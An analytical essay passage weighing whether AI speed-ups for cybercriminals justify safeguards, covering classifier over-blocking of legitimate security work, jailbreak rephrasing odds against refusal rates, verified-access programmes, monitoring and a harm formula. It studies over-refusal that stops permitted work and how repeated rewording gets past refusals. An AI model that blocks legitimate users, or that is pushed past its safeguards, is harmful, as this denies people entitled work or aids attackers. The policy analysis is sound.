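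Defenders also get faster, which Google gives as a reason for recommending only moderate security for models at its cyber level. Anthropic similarly argues that defenders gain more than attackers from a responsibly published software flaw, so it aims to let customers look for flaws that other widely available models could also find.

The speed-up formula also applies to defenders, who must check a flaw, repair it and install the repair after finding it. Suppose finding the flaw takes a fifth of the total effort. A model that finds flaws instantly then raises the number of repaired flaws by at most 25%. Anthropic (2026) reported in October that partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, had found many flaws but had not reduced cyber risk enough. Verizon's breach data similarly show that attackers exploit known flaws faster than organisations fix them. Attackers and defenders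 may both have become more productive, but defenders seem to have sped up a step that wasn't their bottleneck.

Safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Graham Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes how Claude Code blocked a request during ordinary security work. Anthropic approved Helton's application for fuller access within a few days. That delay is tolerable for a professional with a planned project, but not for someone whose network is under attack.

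Even accurate classifiers block many more legitimate requests than criminal ones, because criminal requests are rare. Suppose one request in ten thousand comes from a criminal, and a classifier stops 90% of those requests and 5% of everyone else's. It would block about 550 legitimate requests for every criminal one. The 5% is realistic, since the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimates in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5's safeguards interrupt roughly that share of an ordinary user's queries.

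Mowshowitz nonetheless defends those safeguards. Blocked queries, 5% of the total, go to Opus, an older and weaker model. Anthropic would not have released Fable without the protections, so the realistic alternative was using Opus for every query. This is a good argument for blocking when a model has a dangerous new ability. It is much weaker for a model that only makes known work faster, because nobody would have withheld that model, and blocking would only make its users lose its help on 5% of queries.

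The last objection is that developers wrote their frameworks for severe harm. Anthropic's scaling policy covers only catastrophic risks, while its Usage Policy, which binds every customer, covers other misuse. This division is practical because a company that had to halt its work whenever a model saved criminals a few hours would soon abandon the rule. Anthropic's implied promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years, even though it concerned much graver dangers.

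### The case for

Many small harms can add up to a severe one. GovAI researchers estimate that a 20% rise in cybercrime would add $100 billion a year in harm, even if no single victim lost more than a few thousand dollars. Gains from successive models also compound. If five models in a row each let criminals complete 20% more attacks than the last, the number of attacks grows to about 2.5 times the original.

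This argument shows that severity can't be judged one crime at a time, but greater efficiency increases total harm only if it eases a bottleneck. It is also unclear how much of that harm a company should attribute to its own model, since criminals use several companies' products and free ones.

Supporters can also point out that developers already consider speed and cost when they judge danger. OpenAI's "net new" test is whether an outcome was possible before at the same cost. Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. A jailbreak that "significantly accelerates domain experts" gets the top mark on one of the scale's four axes if the consequences of misuse would be severe.

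Anthropic's scale measures the gain from a jailbreak against the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that had led a model to the flaw that month would have scored highly. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. This baseline suits a company deciding which weakness in its safeguards to fix first, but as a capability threshold it would miss gains that compound over five successive models. The scale also ranks only failures of existing safeguards, so developers can't use it to decide when they should build them.

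The argument about time is stronger. The hacking scores of OpenAI's models nearly tripled in three months of 2025, and its first Critical model came less than seven months after its first High one. Protections can take longer than that to build. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic delayed its newest model because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough, although the company had been blocking most cyber work for months. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that chief executive Dario Amodei was prepared to extend the delay in January.

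The speed-up formula explains why output can rise suddenly after a long series of gains that look harmless. If AI does 80% of the work instantly, output can reach at most five times its original level, but the limit is twenty times at 95% and a hundred times at 99%. An evaluator who waited for a large rise in completed attacks would see little change for most of the series and then have almost no time left to respond.

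But a developer can prepare early without restricting users early. Google's alert thresholds prompt an assessment and a response plan before a model reaches a capability level. In its policy on automated research, Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding protections. In cybersecurity, a developer could likewise commit to testing whole operations and preparing stronger safeguards once a model greatly speeds up attackers, without yet having to block anyone.

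### What developers did

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview although the company had no cyber threshold. It made an early version available internally on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. After tests revealed the model's skill with zero-days, the company announced on April 7 that it would give the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that no AI company had taken this approach with a new model before.

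Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low in the areas its scaling policy covers, and said the policy had not required it to withhold the model. The policy therefore left out the danger that worried the company most. Anthropic held the model back despite strong commercial reasons to sell it, which could be taken as evidence that thresholds are unnecessary. But nothing in the policy would oblige it to do the same again, and outsiders can't check a later model against a threshold that Anthropic never set.

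By June, Anthropic wrote that models of this class had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks". It then released the next one in two forms. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 is the same model without those safeguards, for a few trusted partners. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, observes that cyberattacks had no chapter in Anthropic's report but led to more of its changes than anything else.

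None of this supports a productivity trigger directly, because Anthropic was reacting to a model that could find and use unknown flaws without a person, which is closer to peak capability. Its everyday blocking is more relevant. Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers around four categories of request:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing malware, disabling systems for extortion, moving stolen data out | Block |
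| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits | Block until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure programming, repairing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow |

These categories depend on the task and not on how much the model helps, except in finding flaws, where Anthropic considers what other models can do. A veteran malware author who would only save an afternoon gets the same refusal as a beginner who couldn't write the program alone. Anthropic therefore already blocks some uplift that only improves productivity. It doesn't need to prove severe harm first, because writing malware has so little defensive use that refusing hardly affects legitimate users.

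OpenAI ties its protections more closely to its capability levels. After finding that Astra met the Critical level, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every rewording of a request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would still have slightly better than even odds of succeeding within eight tries. OpenAI tries to prevent this by refusing a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk.

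Refusals that a determined attacker can eventually get around may still deter someone who only wants to save time. If a task takes an expert an hour by hand and five minutes with a cooperative model, eight five-minute attempts take forty minutes and cancel most of the time saved. A novice who can't do the task by hand has much more reason to keep trying.

OpenAI expected these protections to create "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch. It warned that they could interrupt defensive security work, long-running tasks and even work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user might be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's API would stop. OpenAI accepted these disruptions for a model that it believed could attack many well-protected systems, but they would be hard to justify for a model that only wrote code faster.

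Google has no trigger for lesser cyber harms, although it says it may extend its lower, tracked levels to other risks. A large rise in ordinary extortion would fit such a level well, and Google could require lighter safeguards there than at the level for severe harm.

### Safeguards by cost

Whether productivity gains should trigger safeguards depends on the safeguard. Monitoring burdens most customers far less than cancelling a release does, so much weaker evidence can justify it.

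| Safeguard | Main cost | Evidence that would justify it | Is a speed-up enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and bans | Computing, customers' privacy | Some plausible misuse | Yes |
| Verified access | Paperwork and waiting for professionals | A task that helps attackers a lot and has identifiable legitimate users | Sometimes |
| Blocking for everyone | Lost legitimate work | Little legitimate use, or signs that the task is a bottleneck | Only where legitimate use is rare |
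| Withheld release | All the model's benefits to the public, and the developer's revenue | A route to severe harm that existing safeguards don't close | No |
| Paused training | Delay to the whole research programme | Danger from the model or its theft during development | No |

Monitoring best suits uncertain productivity gains because it can also reduce the uncertainty. By linking accounts and counting victims, a developer can find out whether faster attackers are completing more attacks. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models in training and internal testing uses about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because a long attack may consist of requests that each look harmless.

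A developer also needs evidence that its safeguards are running. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic found that its outside data-labelling workers had used its models for eleven months without the classifiers that block biological misuse. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the saved conversations and found no sign of worrying misuse.

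Verified access moves most of the burden from the public to professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers three levels. Defense Access, for work such as responding to incidents, is open to individuals who prove their identity, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access, for authorised break-in tests, is open only to organisations and covers up to 75 people in each. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but has been taking longer because of demand. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews every application for it with the US government and sets no target time.

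These rules favour established firms. A small testing company without industry credentials must have been in business for a year and employ at least two certified testers, so a talented person working alone can't get Red Team Access. Approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, with a model for vetted security firms and researchers that the company made more permissive in June. A speed-up alone can justify verification for a task such as building exploits, because most people never need to do it, but requiring verification for general programming would be absurd.

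Withholding a model needs much stronger evidence, partly because it may achieve little if others don't do the same. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. A post on ai.rud.is gives the example of Mythos 5, which remained restricted while GLM 5.3, a freely available model that the post rates as equally capable, circulated without limits. A productivity gain that criminals can already get from a free model is a particularly poor reason to withhold another.

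Developers that publish their models' weights face a harder choice, because they can't monitor, verify or reliably block users after release. A speed-up too small to justify withholding the model may therefore trigger no safeguards.

Criminals working faster is no reason to pause training, because a criminal gains nothing from a model still in training unless someone steals it. Training pauses address a different danger, that developers will lose control of their models. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned run until August 28 while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its own models. According to Johnson, Amodei also favours training pauses as a way of keeping control of models, and suggests that a federal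 body decide when one is needed.

### A test in four questions

Before a developer moves from monitoring to something more expensive, it should ask whether the faster step was the bottleneck, how much completed operations rose, whether the added harm reaches the severity its framework names, and whether defenders gained as much. The last three can go into one calculation:

added harm = *B* × [(1 + *a*(*g* − 1)) × (1 − *d*) − 1]

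*B* is the yearly harm from this type of crime without the model. Attackers who adopt the model cause a share *a* of that harm, and their completed operations rise by a factor of *g*. Defenders' own gains cut the success of all attacks by a proportion *d*. If the step the model speeds up wasn't a bottleneck, *g* is 1 and the model adds no harm.

If attackers responsible for 16% of the estimated $500 billion in annual harm each complete 3.6 times as many operations and defenders gain nothing, the added harm is $208 billion, just over the $200 billion threshold for severe harm. If defenders make attacks 10% less likely to succeed, the added harm falls to $137 billion, and at 29% it falls to zero. The calculation assumes that each additional attack does as much damage as earlier ones and that victims never run out, so it probably overstates the effect of large gains.

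Developers will rarely know *a*, *g* or *d* well. OpenAI acts when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, which is sensible when the possible harm is extreme. But if a speed-up were the threshold, the same rule would restrict almost every model, because nobody can rule out that a faster tool will add some victims. When a gain has no known effect on throughput, it is better to monitor, measure whole operations within a fixed period, and publish what would lead to stronger safeguards.

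### Phishing text, malware and automated intrusion

Faster phishing text mostly fails the test's first question. Phishing's share of breaches stayed flat in Verizon's data despite heavy use of AI, so writing messages apparently wasn't holding these attackers back. The answer is less certain for fraud, because fraudsters may spend more of their time writing. If a fraudster spends a tenth of the working day writing opening messages, instant text would produce at most 11% more victims. Even if victims report only a tenth of their losses, universal adoption would add about $75 billion a year to losses worldwide.

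If a model also conducts the conversations, and these take up 70% of a fraudster's time, the fraudster's output could grow to at most 3.3 times its current level. With the same generous correction for unreported losses, adoption by fraudsters responsible for 13% of the damage could add $200 billion in losses. If victims report 90% of losses, even universal adoption would add only $175 billion. The conclusion therefore depends on how much of the fraud AI takes over and on the reporting rate, which nobody knows well.

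Blocking persuasive text would affect anyone who writes advertisements or fundraising letters. Anthropic leaves fraud and social engineering without malware outside the scope of its cyber classifiers, though separate classifiers cover some of these topics. Monitoring is better suited to catching scams. One message asking for money may be innocent, but an account holding two hundred near-identical romantic conversations probably isn't. A developer that found such accounts receiving payments from more victims each month would have good evidence for stronger measures.

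Faster malware coding usually doesn't justify safeguards when the user is already skilled. If programming takes up 15% of a criminal group's work, making it instant would raise the group's output by at most 18%. Criminals can also already buy ready-made ransomware. If the user couldn't have written the program without the model, the case belongs under the novice-uplift criterion.

In cybercrime, a measured productivity gain shouldn't decide whether a developer blocks a request. Refusing to write malware does little harm to defenders, who mainly need to analyse it, and Anthropic allows that. But criminals also need ordinary software, such as a program for tracking victims or a payment page. A model speeds up that work too, and a developer can't refuse it without refusing every small business that wants the same thing, which leaves monitoring as the only safeguard.

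The cases of the crew and the firewall intruder both suggest that automated intrusion is the clearest candidate for a bottleneck. A model that breaks into networks without a person provides more than a productivity gain. How much output rises still depends on the rest of the operation, so it mattered that the 2025 extortionist also had Claude's help with the ransom demands.

Severity is harder to show. Excluding fraud, losses come to roughly $120 billion a year worldwide, with the same generous correction. To add $200 billion, attackers responsible for 18% of that damage would each have to complete ten times as many operations. That would have seemed far-fetched in 2025, but it is less so now that a model can cheaply break into AISI's hardest test network. Avoiding detection remains an obstacle, though it isn't clear that defenders have kept up.

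This is enough to justify blocking the public from using the model for automated intrusion, giving verified defenders access, and delaying release until the blocks work. A developer doesn't have to be sure that the total will reach $200 billion, because few legitimate users need a model to break into networks unattended, and most of those who do can be identified.

Whether a productivity gain warrants safeguards can change when another model removes a different limit. If the crew is limited by how fast it can break in, a tool that doubles its speed at studying targets and negotiating adds no victims. Once another model does the fifth member's work of breaking in, the same tool would take the crew from forty victims a month to eighty. A developer that had tested the tool a year earlier and found that it only saved time would have to test it again, even though the tool had not changed.
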